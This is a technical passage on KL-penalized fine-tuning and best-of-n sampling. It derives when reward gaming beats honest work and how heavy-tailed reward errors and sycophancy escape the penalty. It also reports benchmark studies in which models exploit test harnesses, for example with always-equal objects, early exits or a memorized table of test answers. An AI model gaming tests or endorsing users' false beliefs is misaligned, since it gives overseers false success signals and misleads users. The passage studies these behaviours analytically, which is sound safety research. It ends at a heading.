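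The team tested whether these few changes mattered by letting the original model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, and substituting a trained model's tokens only where the two models disagreed strongly. About 38 substitutions per response raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching one of the trained models. Matching a stronger trained model, which scored 44%, took about 280 substitutions per response. Accuracy rose steadily as the team allowed more substitutions, so no single choice accounted for the gain.

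The formula gives a surprisingly low minimum KL divergence from the base model for this improvement. Raising average accuracy from 8% to 25% requires an average of at least 0.13 nats per problem, and raising it to 44% requires at least 0.47. The true minimum is higher if the gains fall on problems that the base model almost never solves. Training that adjusts choices throughout a response probably produces a much larger divergence. The measurements in *Sparse but Critical* can't be used to determine how much larger, because they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds ln 2 at any token and doesn't add up to the KL divergence.

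### The price of best-of-n

Best-of-n involves no training, but keeping the highest-scoring of n responses still produces a new policy with its own divergence from the base model. The usual formula for it is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model by ranking the base model's responses by reward and letting u be the fraction that score below a given response. A response at rank u is the best of n if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the response's probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u]. The average of ln u among winners is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

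The formula gives a divergence of 0.6 nats at n = 4, 1.8 at n = 16 and 3.2 at n = 64. Always landing in the top 1/n of responses would take ln n nats. Best-of-n takes up to a nat less, partly because for large n it misses the top 1/n about 37% of the time. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, large divergences are impractical to reach this way. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* puts the n needed for 10 nats at around 60,000.

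Many papers, including the one by Stiennon and colleagues, treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is generally an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most give the better output every time, so its divergence from the base model never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

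*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact if every response has a different reward and the rewards under the base model have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. A model with a limit on response length has finitely many responses, so it can't meet these conditions, but it may come close. According to Beirami and colleagues, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no two responses have the same reward and none has a probability above δ. For n = 16 and δ = one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. The bound is too large to be useful for a yes-or-no question, because one of the two answers must have a probability of at least one half.

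Pass-or-fail rewards violate the condition in another way, because all passing responses tie. If the base model passes 1% of the time, best-of-16 passes 15% of the time and diverges from the base model by 0.27 nats, well under 1.8.

Two policies with the same divergence from the base model can give a rare strategy very different probabilities. Best-of-16 sampling multiplies the probability of any response by at most 16, so a one-in-a-million strategy stays below 16 in a million, however high its reward. A trained policy with the same divergence of 1.8 nats could follow that strategy about 16% of the time if the divergence came only from making the strategy more likely.

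### Difficulty, computing cost and description length

A hard task may require little divergence from the base model. If a strong base model solves hard algebra problems nine times out of ten, always solving them requires a divergence of 0.1 nats. Writing a summary entirely in capital letters takes no skill, but if the base model does it once in a million summaries, always doing it requires 13.8 nats.

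A strategy's divergence from the base model is also different from the computation needed to find it or carry it out. A strategy with probability p under the base model takes 1/p draws to appear on average, so search time grows exponentially with the divergence, ln(1/p). A 13.8-nat strategy takes about a million draws, and training may never find it even if its reward would easily outweigh the penalty. Once a policy has learned the strategy, the penalty is the same whether learning it took an hour or a month. Length alone doesn't add to the penalty either. A policy can write 10,000 tokens of reasoning with no divergence, as long as the base model would have written them too.

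Description length can be measured in two ways. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A program that prints the letter "a" a thousand times is very short, but the base model may almost never respond that way. An ordinary story has no short program, yet writing some ordinary story requires no divergence from the base model. The second measure is length in a code built from the base model, which gives shorter codes to more probable things. An event of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits in this code. This is the KL divergence required to always follow a strategy of probability p, expressed in bits instead of nats (13.8 nats is about 20 bits). How closely the two measures agree depends on the probabilities the base model has learned.

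### The same strategy on different prompts

A strategy's base rate depends on the prompt. A base model might rhyme once in 100 times when asked for a summary, but it will nearly always rhyme when asked for a rhyming summary, and always rhyming then requires almost no divergence from the base model. A table of stored answers is probably much more likely when a coding prompt includes the test cases than when it doesn't mention tests, so the divergence required to game the same task could differ by several nats.

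Because training averages the divergence over prompts, a policy can keep it low by gaming only where the base model is already fairly likely to do so. Suppose a strategy has a base rate of 1 in 10 on 1% of prompts and one in a million on the rest. Always following it gives an average divergence of 13.7 nats per prompt. Following it only on the favorable 1% gives 2.3 nats on each of those prompts and zero elsewhere, for an average of 0.02. Calculating the divergence from the strategy's average base rate, about 1 in 1,000, would give 6.9 nats, which is wrong for both policies.

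Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows some behavior. If the answers come from the base model, this is the base rate. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability among n queries falls as a power of n. For the base model, that negative logarithm is the smallest KL divergence needed to always show the behavior on the most favorable query. If it were 10 nats among 100 queries and 8 among 1,000, the law would predict 6.4 among 10,000.

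Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A tenfold error in a strategy's base rate changes its estimated divergence by 2.3 nats, so even rough estimates of probability can give usable estimates of divergence.

Sampling alone fails when the base rate is far below one over the number of samples. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, the count is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ (a price of 23 nats) or 10⁻²⁰ (46 nats). More efficient estimators exist, but the price formula needs the probability of a behavior under repeated sampling from one fixed prompt, and some of them estimate a different quantity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates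 how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, and contrasts this with work on the fixed-prompt probability.

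## When gaming is cheaper than honest improvement

A policy that can earn reward either by gaming or by honest work will favor whichever has the better combination of base rate and reward. Suppose that on some prompt the base model games with probability p_G and does the task properly with probability p_H, and that the two strategies earn r_G and r_H. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales, so its odds of gaming rather than working honestly are

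(p_G / p_H) · exp( [r_G − r_H] / β ).

If gaming pays more but is rarer under the base model, it overtakes honest work when β falls below

(r_G − r_H) / ln(p_H / p_G).

The logarithm is the difference between the two strategies' divergences from the base model, ln(1/p_G) and ln(1/p_H). The threshold is therefore the extra reward from gaming per extra nat of divergence.

### The threshold

Suppose the base model games the task with probability one in a million and works honestly with probability 0.1, and gaming earns one more point of reward. Always gaming requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base model, while always working honestly requires 2.3. Gaming is therefore favored when β, the KL coefficient, is below 1/11.5, or 0.087. At β = 0.1, just above this threshold, the odds of gaming over honest work are 0.22. At β = 0.05 they are about 4,850, because halving β squares the exponential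 factor exp(1/β), from about 22,000 to about 485 million, while the ratio of the base rates stays the same.

The base model may also fail at the task, which limits how much a strong KL penalty can help. Suppose 90% of its responses fail and earn 0, about 10% are honest and earn 1, and one in a million games the reward and earns 2. After fine-tuning, honest responses outnumber failures when the penalty coefficient β is below 0.46, and gaming responses outnumber honest ones when β is below 0.087, so honest responses are the most common for any β between those values. If only one in a thousand base responses is honest and the gaming rate is unchanged, both thresholds are about 0.145 and the range disappears. At lower honest rates, no β makes honest responses the most common.

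If gaming is more common than honest work in the base model and also earns more reward, it remains more likely after fine-tuning at every value of the KL penalty coefficient β. If gaming is more common but earns less reward, it remains more likely only when β is large enough. For example, if the base model games with probability 0.1 and does honest work with probability 0.001, and honest work earns one more point of reward, then honest work becomes more likely than gaming only when β is below 0.22.

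Partial credit can give gaming a higher reward than an honest attempt. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, and left three loopholes in the test harness. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything, so the program passed every comparison without solving the problem. An honest program that passes 60% of the tests earns 0.4 points less. With the base rates in the first example, gaming would become more likely than such honest programs when β fell below 0.035.

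Some training recipes periodically reset the frozen base model to the current policy, which has the same effect on the optimum as lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this at a given β lead to the optimum for β/k, so two rounds at β = 0.1 would take the odds in the first example from 0.22 to 4,850. In the paper's experiments, resets matched a lower β in reward-model score but achieved a significantly higher true reward. Two training methods with the same optimum can thus produce different amounts of gaming during training.

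### When reward varies within a strategy

A reward model rarely gives two honest solutions exactly the same score. When rewards vary within a strategy, the odds formula needs the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses in that strategy instead of a single exponential. We can define the strategy's effective reward as β times the logarithm of this average. The effective reward is close to the strategy's average reward when β is large and approaches its highest reward as β goes to 0.

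The general result in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* implies that a strategy's effective reward is also the highest value of average reward minus β times divergence that a policy can reach while always following the strategy. The divergence here is from the base model's distribution of responses within that strategy.

For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the effective reward exceeds the average by σ²/(2β). If honest rewards in the first example have a standard deviation of 0.3, this adds 0.45 points at β = 0.1, and the odds of gaming fall from 0.22 to about 0.002. The strategy whose rewards vary more gets the larger increase. But honest scores usually have a maximum, since a program can't pass more than all of its tests. If gaming earns more than that maximum, it still overtakes honest work at a low enough β.

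When rewards vary within a strategy, weakening the penalty can also change which strategy gains probability. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example with two groups of responses. Responses in the first group always earn 1, while those in the second usually earn 0 and occasionally earn a large reward. If that reward is 5 and its probability is 1%, the second group averages only 0.05. At β = 1, the first group has the higher average of exp(reward/β), 2.72 against 2.47, and gains probability. At β = 0.5, the second group's average is about 30 times as high as the first's. Average rewards can therefore be expected to predict the effect of training only under a strong penalty.

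### Gradual improvement and sudden jumps

A model can raise its average reward by doing everything slightly better or by occasionally doing something that earns a very large reward. The KL penalty is very different for these two strategies.

If the rewards for the base model's ordinary work follow a normal distribution, the square-root relation between reward and divergence implies that raising the average reward by k standard deviations requires a divergence of at least k²/2 nats. The policy that achieves this minimum reweights responses exponentially by reward, which moves the bell curve up by k standard deviations without changing its width. For a response z standard deviations above the old average, the log ratio of new to old probability is kz − k²/2. The divergence is the average of this log ratio under the new policy, where z averages k, so it equals k² − k²/2 = k²/2.

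Suppose the base model also has a gaming strategy that it uses once in a million responses and that scores 20 standard deviations above average. To raise the average score by 3 standard deviations, the policy can game 15% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its KL divergence from the base model is then about 1.65 nats, compared with 4.5 nats for improving all responses.

| Gain in average reward, in standard deviations | Improving everything, in nats | Gaming occasionally, in nats | How often the policy games |
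|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.65 | 15% |
| 10 | 50 | 6.2 | 50% |

Small gains take less divergence through honest improvement than through gaming. But each further standard deviation of gradual, honest improvement takes more divergence than the last, while the rate for gaming stays between about 0.5 and 0.7 nats per standard deviation throughout the table.

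As β falls from a high value, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty first improves its ordinary work, but it switches to gaming early. When β reaches about 1.42 standard deviations of reward per nat, ordinary work has gained only 0.7 standard deviations, and gaming becomes the more probable choice. Ziegler and colleagues used much lower values of β on the same scale, 0.1 and 0.03.

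The calculation would be the same for an honest technique with the same base rate and reward, so the penalty favors large jumps in reward, whether or not they come from gaming. It ends up favoring gaming when a flawed reward model gives some odd text a score that no honest answer can reach. This can't happen with a pass-or-fail reward, because an honest pass already gets the maximum score. The k²/2 figure also assumes a normal distribution. If the base model produces excellent answers more often than that implies, large honest gains require less divergence.

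### When gaming and honest work earn the same reward

A real solution and a table of stored answers earn the same point from a test suite, so the exponential factor is 1 and the odds of gaming are p_G/p_H at every β. Gaming's share of the passing answers to a prompt is then

p_G / (p_G + p_H).

In the table, the honest base rate falls while the base rate of gaming stays at 0.001, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.9 nats. The last three columns give the best policy at β = 0.1, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

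| Honest base rate | Price of always working honestly, in nats | Gaming's share of passing answers | Policy works honestly | Policy games | Policy fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 50% | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 99% | 1% | 95% | 4% |

Changing β affects the failure rate but not the third column. If a developer raises β to stop the gaming in the last row, the model fails more often, but the answers that pass still split 99 to 1.

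Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this invariance as a baseline for judging whether real training adds gaming, which depends on how training departs from the optimum. They stress that the invariance holds for each prompt separately. Gaming's share of the passing answers pooled from many prompts can rise even when the odds on each prompt stay fixed.

Suppose we pool the passing answers to two prompts, one from the first row of the table and one from the last. The base model produces nearly all of its passing answers on the easy prompt, so gaming accounts for only 0.4% of the pooled total. As β goes to 0, the best policy passes both prompts every time, so each prompt supplies half of the passing answers and gaming's share rises to about 50%. The same effect raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in Li and colleagues' small experiment on single-digit multiplication.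 If a study reports only pooled shares, this effect could look like a growing preference for gaming.

### Harder tasks

The task gets harder with each row of the table, while the exploit stays equally easy to find. The base model games 0.1% of the time in every row, but the best policy games 0.2% of the time in the first row and 95% in the last. Several experiments have varied difficulty in this way, but they used finished models whose base rates nobody had measured, so they can test only the direction of the effect.

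Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multistep tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Each task had a standard version and a hard one. The hard version had more data, decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Claude's rise is too small to be statistically significant by itself.

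Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the difficulty of the task and of the hack separately. They gave five models text games with a simulated file system that contained the hidden solution and exposed a bug in the game's code. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. When they made the solution file harder to reach by burying it under more folders and, at the highest level, encrypting it, the hack rate fell. Both results are in the direction the formula predicts. But each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, and opening the solution file counted as a hack even if the model was just exploring.

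The gap between passing tests and doing the job seems to widen on very large tasks. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined those features. The gap between the two pass rates grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. Instead of a working compiler, one agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it must come from agents that tried to build a working system and got the interactions between features wrong.

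Difficulty can also make gaming harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured cheating as a share of the answers that passed the visible tests, which is close to the share in the formula. For every model tested, this share was lower on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval benchmark. The paper attributes the difference to hacks being harder to carry out on harder problems. In the formula, p_G must then have fallen by a larger factor than p_H. The two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that varies one task at a time.

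The link with difficulty could also have an explanation besides the formula. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracked an internal signal that a task is going badly and found that it rose before models hacked. In one test, the coding tasks were impossible because their test cases conflicted. In another, the model had access to a forbidden function that returned the answer, though only five of the runs analyzed contained hacks. If failing itself makes a model more likely to cheat, difficulty raises p_G as well as lowering p_H. The formula allows for this, because p_G is the probability on a particular prompt, but the table holds p_G constant, so it would understate the effect of difficulty.

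### More capable models

A more capable base model solves more problems honestly, which raises p_H, and finds more loopholes, which raises p_G. If both strategies earn the same reward, only the ratio p_G/p_H matters. When the base model already solves a task honestly half the time, raising p_H can at most halve the odds of gaming, because p_H can't exceed 1, while p_G might still grow a thousandfold. On tasks the model almost never solves, p_H can also grow by a large factor.

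Developers also tend to train better models on harder tasks, which keeps p_H down. Some tricks work however hard the problem is. Another loophole in Beigi and colleagues' harness, for example, lets a program exit before the tests can fail. These arguments suggest that greater capability won't eliminate gaming, but they don't establish which rate grows faster.

Two studies suggest that stronger models game less. In Zhao and colleagues' study, nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden results was smaller, though never zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models hacked less, but its 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with clean data and an improved reward.

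Larger models may also be better at figuring out what a flawed test accepts. Beigi and colleagues observed that larger models trained on rewards from such tests began to reason explicitly about how to satisfy the reward. In their main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model's hack rate approached 65% by the end of training, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. This shows that a fairly capable model can learn to game heavily, but it doesn't show that a smaller model would game less.

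Finished models are also hard to compare because developers train them differently. Thaman tested two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained network. The one trained mainly on demonstrations exploited 0.6% of tasks, while the one trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained network exploited 13.9%. On Roth and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B had similar hack rates, 8.5% and 9.0%, although GPT-5.4 won 52% of its games without hacking and Gemma won 40%. Researchers would need to sample from base models of different sizes and count both kinds of passing answer to find out how capability affects the two base rates. None of these studies reports doing so.

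### Sycophancy, where gaming starts out common

Some ways of winning undeserved approval are already common in the base model. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy in the narrow sense of endorsing a false belief the user has expressed. Suppose a base model does this on 40% of such prompts. Doing it every time requires a divergence of only 0.9 nats from the base model. At β = 0.1, rewarding endorsement 0.1 points more than the alternative raises the rate to 64%.

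Shapira and colleagues prove a general formula for how much the best policy changes the frequency of any behavior. Let g be 1 for responses that show the behavior and 0 for the rest. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so where they write β, the formulas below have 1/β. The change is

Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

where the covariance is over the base model's responses and Z is the average of exp(r/β). To derive this, note that the behavior's frequency under the best policy is the base model's average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the base model's average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z.

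If p is the base rate of sycophancy, M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over sycophantic responses and M₀ is the average over the others, the change becomes

p · (1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀) / Z.

Training to the optimum therefore amplifies sycophancy on a prompt exactly when sycophantic responses have a higher effective reward than non-sycophantic ones (M₁ > M₀). When the penalty is strong, this condition reduces to sycophantic responses having the higher average reward.

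Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p(1 − p) is nearly zero when the base model is confident regardless of what the user thinks, and conclude that this effectively eliminates amplification. That is right when the penalty is strong. If M₁ is twice M₀, sycophancy rises from 50% to 67%, but from 1% to only 2%. But when the penalty is weak, sycophancy can become common even if its base rate is low, because Z also depends on p. A one-point reward lead at β = 0.1 makes M₁ about 22,000 times M₀, which raises sycophancy from 1% to 99.5%.

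The reward lead comes from labelers' preferences. If the reward model can represent those preferences exactly, agreeing responses have the higher average reward when the average log odds of a labeler preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one are positive. Labelers can choose agreeing responses in most comparisons even when those responses have the lower average reward. Suppose all correcting responses have the same reward, and labelers prefer nine-tenths of the agreeing responses to them 60% of the time and the remaining tenth 1% of the time. Labelers then choose agreeing responses in 54% of comparisons, but the average reward of those responses is lower because the strong preference against a tenth of them affects the average log odds more than it affects the share of comparisons.

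Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions with a misleading remark from the user, such as a wrong guess or "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. But the two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, so some of the difference in reward could come from an encouraging tone rather than from agreement itself.

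These measurements predicted the effect of best-of-n selection from a separate model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward models favored agreement and fell on the others. A model trained with proximal policy optimization was also more sycophantic than the demonstration-trained model it started from, though Shapira and colleagues compared only one such pair. The formula allows for such an overall rise even if the reward models favor correction on most prompts, because the total depends on the size of the change on each prompt.

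They also derive a correction to the reward that stops amplification. On a prompt where the user is wrong and M₁ exceeds M₀, it subtracts β · ln(M₁/M₀) from the reward of every agreeing response. This amount is the difference between the two effective rewards, so subtracting it makes them equal and returns the odds to those of the base model. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base model on that prompt.

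Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The correction requires a program that reliably recognizes agreement, and a policy trained against that program may learn to agree in ways the program misses, such as selective framing. Even if the correction works perfectly, a model that endorsed false beliefs 40% of the time before training will still do so 40% of the time afterward.

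## Rare, very large rewards and the limits of the penalty

If a one-in-a-million response scores 20 standard deviations above average, a large gain in reward may take less KL divergence through gaming than through real improvement. Some rewards have no ceiling, so even rarer responses can score higher. Kwa and colleagues proved that if very high scores aren't rare enough, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while delivering hardly more true utility than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

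They write the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error:

r = V + X

Whether the penalty protects V then depends on how X is distributed over the base model's responses, and above all on how quickly the probability of very large values falls as they get larger.

### Heavy and light tails

The distribution of a random variable X is heavy-tailed if P(X > t) falls more slowly than every decaying exponential as t grows, meaning that e^(at) · P(X > t) goes to infinity for every positive a. Otherwise, it is light-tailed.

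The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. The lognormal distribution, Student's t and the power laws are heavy-tailed. For example, a power law with P(X > t) = 1/t² for t above 1 has an average of 2, but X exceeds 10 about once in 100 draws and 10,000 about once in 100 million.

If two independent heavy-tailed draws have a very large sum, one is probably extreme and the other ordinary, whereas two normal draws of equal variance with a very large sum are probably both fairly large. A very high proxy reward is a heavy-tailed sum of utility and error, so it may reflect high utility or only a large error.

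### High reward at almost no divergence

To construct their policy, Kwa and colleagues choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t. They leave the relative odds unchanged among the responses above the threshold, and also among those below it. Since every score above t is worth more than t, the average reward rises by at least about c. The price formula, applied to the strategy of scoring above t, gives a divergence of roughly

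(c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / P(X > t) ].

With a heavy tail, ln[1/P(X > t)] grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c or more.

If the reward follows the power law above, scores above t average 2t, so the policy needs to exceed t with probability 10/t to gain 20 points.

| Threshold | Base model exceeds it | Policy exceeds it | Gain in average reward | KL from base, in nats |
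|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 20.0 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 20.0 | 0.00015 |

By the k²/2 rule, a normal reward with unit variance would require 200 nats for the same gain of 20. An exponential reward with a mean of 1 would require 17 nats.

A larger β doesn't solve the problem. With a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses is infinite for every β, so the formula for the best policy can't be normalized. No best policy exists, because for any policy there is another with a higher objective value.

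With light tails, the divergence limits the possible gain, and this limit shrinks to zero as the divergence does. So if true utility is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, a policy far down the table gains a lot of reward but almost no utility. For normally distributed utility, a divergence of 0.0105 nats can raise the average by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of scores to language models. Because the only randomness comes from the model, a suitable choice of next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over responses, including the one in their construction. Neither the original result nor the extension requires the error to be independent of utility.

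### When the error is light-tailed and independent

The positive results do require independence. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V, so utility is the same as it would be after training on V alone at the same β, although the error adds to the divergence.

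Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are also light-tailed and V has no upper limit, average utility grows without bound as β goes to 0. Strictly, this requires tails that fall faster than every exponential. For example, if the error is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less.

For normal distributions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the utility to expect from a response with proxy reward r:

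E[V | r] = E[V] + (r − E[r]) · Var(V) / [ Var(V) + Var(X) ].

Gains in proxy reward thus divide between utility and error in proportion to their variances. If utility has variance 4 and error has variance 1, a response scoring 10 points above average has, on average, 8 points of extra utility and 2 of extra error. The best policy produces the same split, raising utility V by Var(V)/β and error X by Var(X)/β. Proxy reward therefore rises more than utility does, an effect known as regressional Goodhart, but more proxy reward still means more utility.

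In their experiments, Gao and colleagues saw true utility rise and then fall, so at least one assumption behind the formula must have failed. They attribute this mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping.

Tails matter in a similar way when we filter responses instead of training a policy. Suppose the error follows the 1/t² power law and we keep only responses with a proxy reward above 10,000. A response with zero utility needs an error above 10,000 to pass. A response with a utility of 2 needs an error above 9,998, which is only 1.0004 times as likely, so the filter hardly favors the better response. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 10, the better response would be about 80 million times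 as likely to pass.

Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns when utility V and error X are independent, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails. If the error has a much heavier tail than utility, the average utility of responses that meet the threshold returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without bound as the threshold rises.

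Simulations of best-of-n drew n pairs of independent utility and error values and kept the pair with the highest sum, for n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the utility of the kept pair continued to rise as n grew. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student's t errors, it started to fall at an n of around 100 or 1,000.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze best-of-n when utility has an upper limit, as it does for a pass-or-fail outcome. With independent normal errors, utility approaches its maximum as n grows. With Laplace (two-sided exponential) errors, it levels off between the base model's average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the base model's average.

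It can take a very large n for utility to fall back. In simulations up to n = 512, Gui and colleagues found clear declines in utility for Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees of freedom mean a heavier tail. With 30 degrees of freedom, utility was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha, to see whether real rewards have heavy tails. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the evidence that the tail was truly heavy was ambiguous, and a standard estimate was consistent with light tails.

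Random tokens are a poor substitute for a base model's responses, so another test used 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores for these were approximately normally distributed.

Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they then used an adversarial search to find strings that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. If rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by 5.2 standard deviations. The search therefore found an error in the reward model, but exploiting it would incur an extremely large penalty relative to the gain in reward.

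The search covered only a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences, so it can't rule out a better string. The 16,000 samples had a 1.6% chance of including a one-in-a-million response. Gui and colleagues prove that a finite pool of responses can't show that best-of-n will keep improving once n exceeds the size of the pool, because a defect among the very highest-scoring responses may not appear in the pool.

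Estimates of tail shape can also produce false positives. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for diagnosing them. Even if r is light-tailed, the error X may not be, since a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed utility could offset each other, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

### Light-tailed errors that depend on utility

The more serious weakness is the assumption of independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at each level of utility, yet optimization still achieves nothing. In their example, utility is standard normal, and errors are normal with variance 4 for responses with utility between −1 and 1 and zero for all other responses.

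A score above 6 is then about 1.3 million times as likely to come from a middling response as from one with a utility above 6. As the threshold rises, the average utility of responses that score above it approaches zero, the base model's average.

Utility can even fall below that average. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed but vary most for the worst responses, best-of-n eventually selects the worst responses. A reward model that scores bad answers especially inconsistently would have this problem.

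Real reward models often seem less consistent in scoring wrong answers than correct ones. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, mostly in mathematics and coding. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance.

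If both groups have normally distributed scores and the wrong answers vary more, best-of-n eventually picks a wrong answer almost every time. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at around

n = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / ( 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ) ],

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this gives an n of about 260.

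Training a policy on these scores leads to the same problem. When β is below 0.345, wrong answers have a higher effective reward, μ + σ²/(2β), than correct ones, so training to the optimum makes wrong answers more common than in the base model, even though neither group's scores have a heavy tail.

How often this causes trouble depends on the task. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses contained a smaller share of correct answers than the full set. All six were on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programs.

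One of the six involved Starling-7B. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking one at random. Kwa and colleagues had found that a version of this model produced approximately normally distributed scores on text written by Llama, so a light tail on that text did not guarantee good selection on code.

This also limits what one can learn from the scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) recommends ordinary best-of-n when rewards are light-tailed and more cautious selection when they are heavy-tailed. It estimates how heavy the tail is from the scores. But a heavy tail is harmless if the extreme scores belong to correct answers. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, the spread of the top scores was no better than chance at predicting when limiting n would help, but checking whether high-scoring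 answers were correct predicted it well.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and utility explains the decline Gao and colleagues observed. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on flawed rewards has worked so far.

### Would training find these policies?

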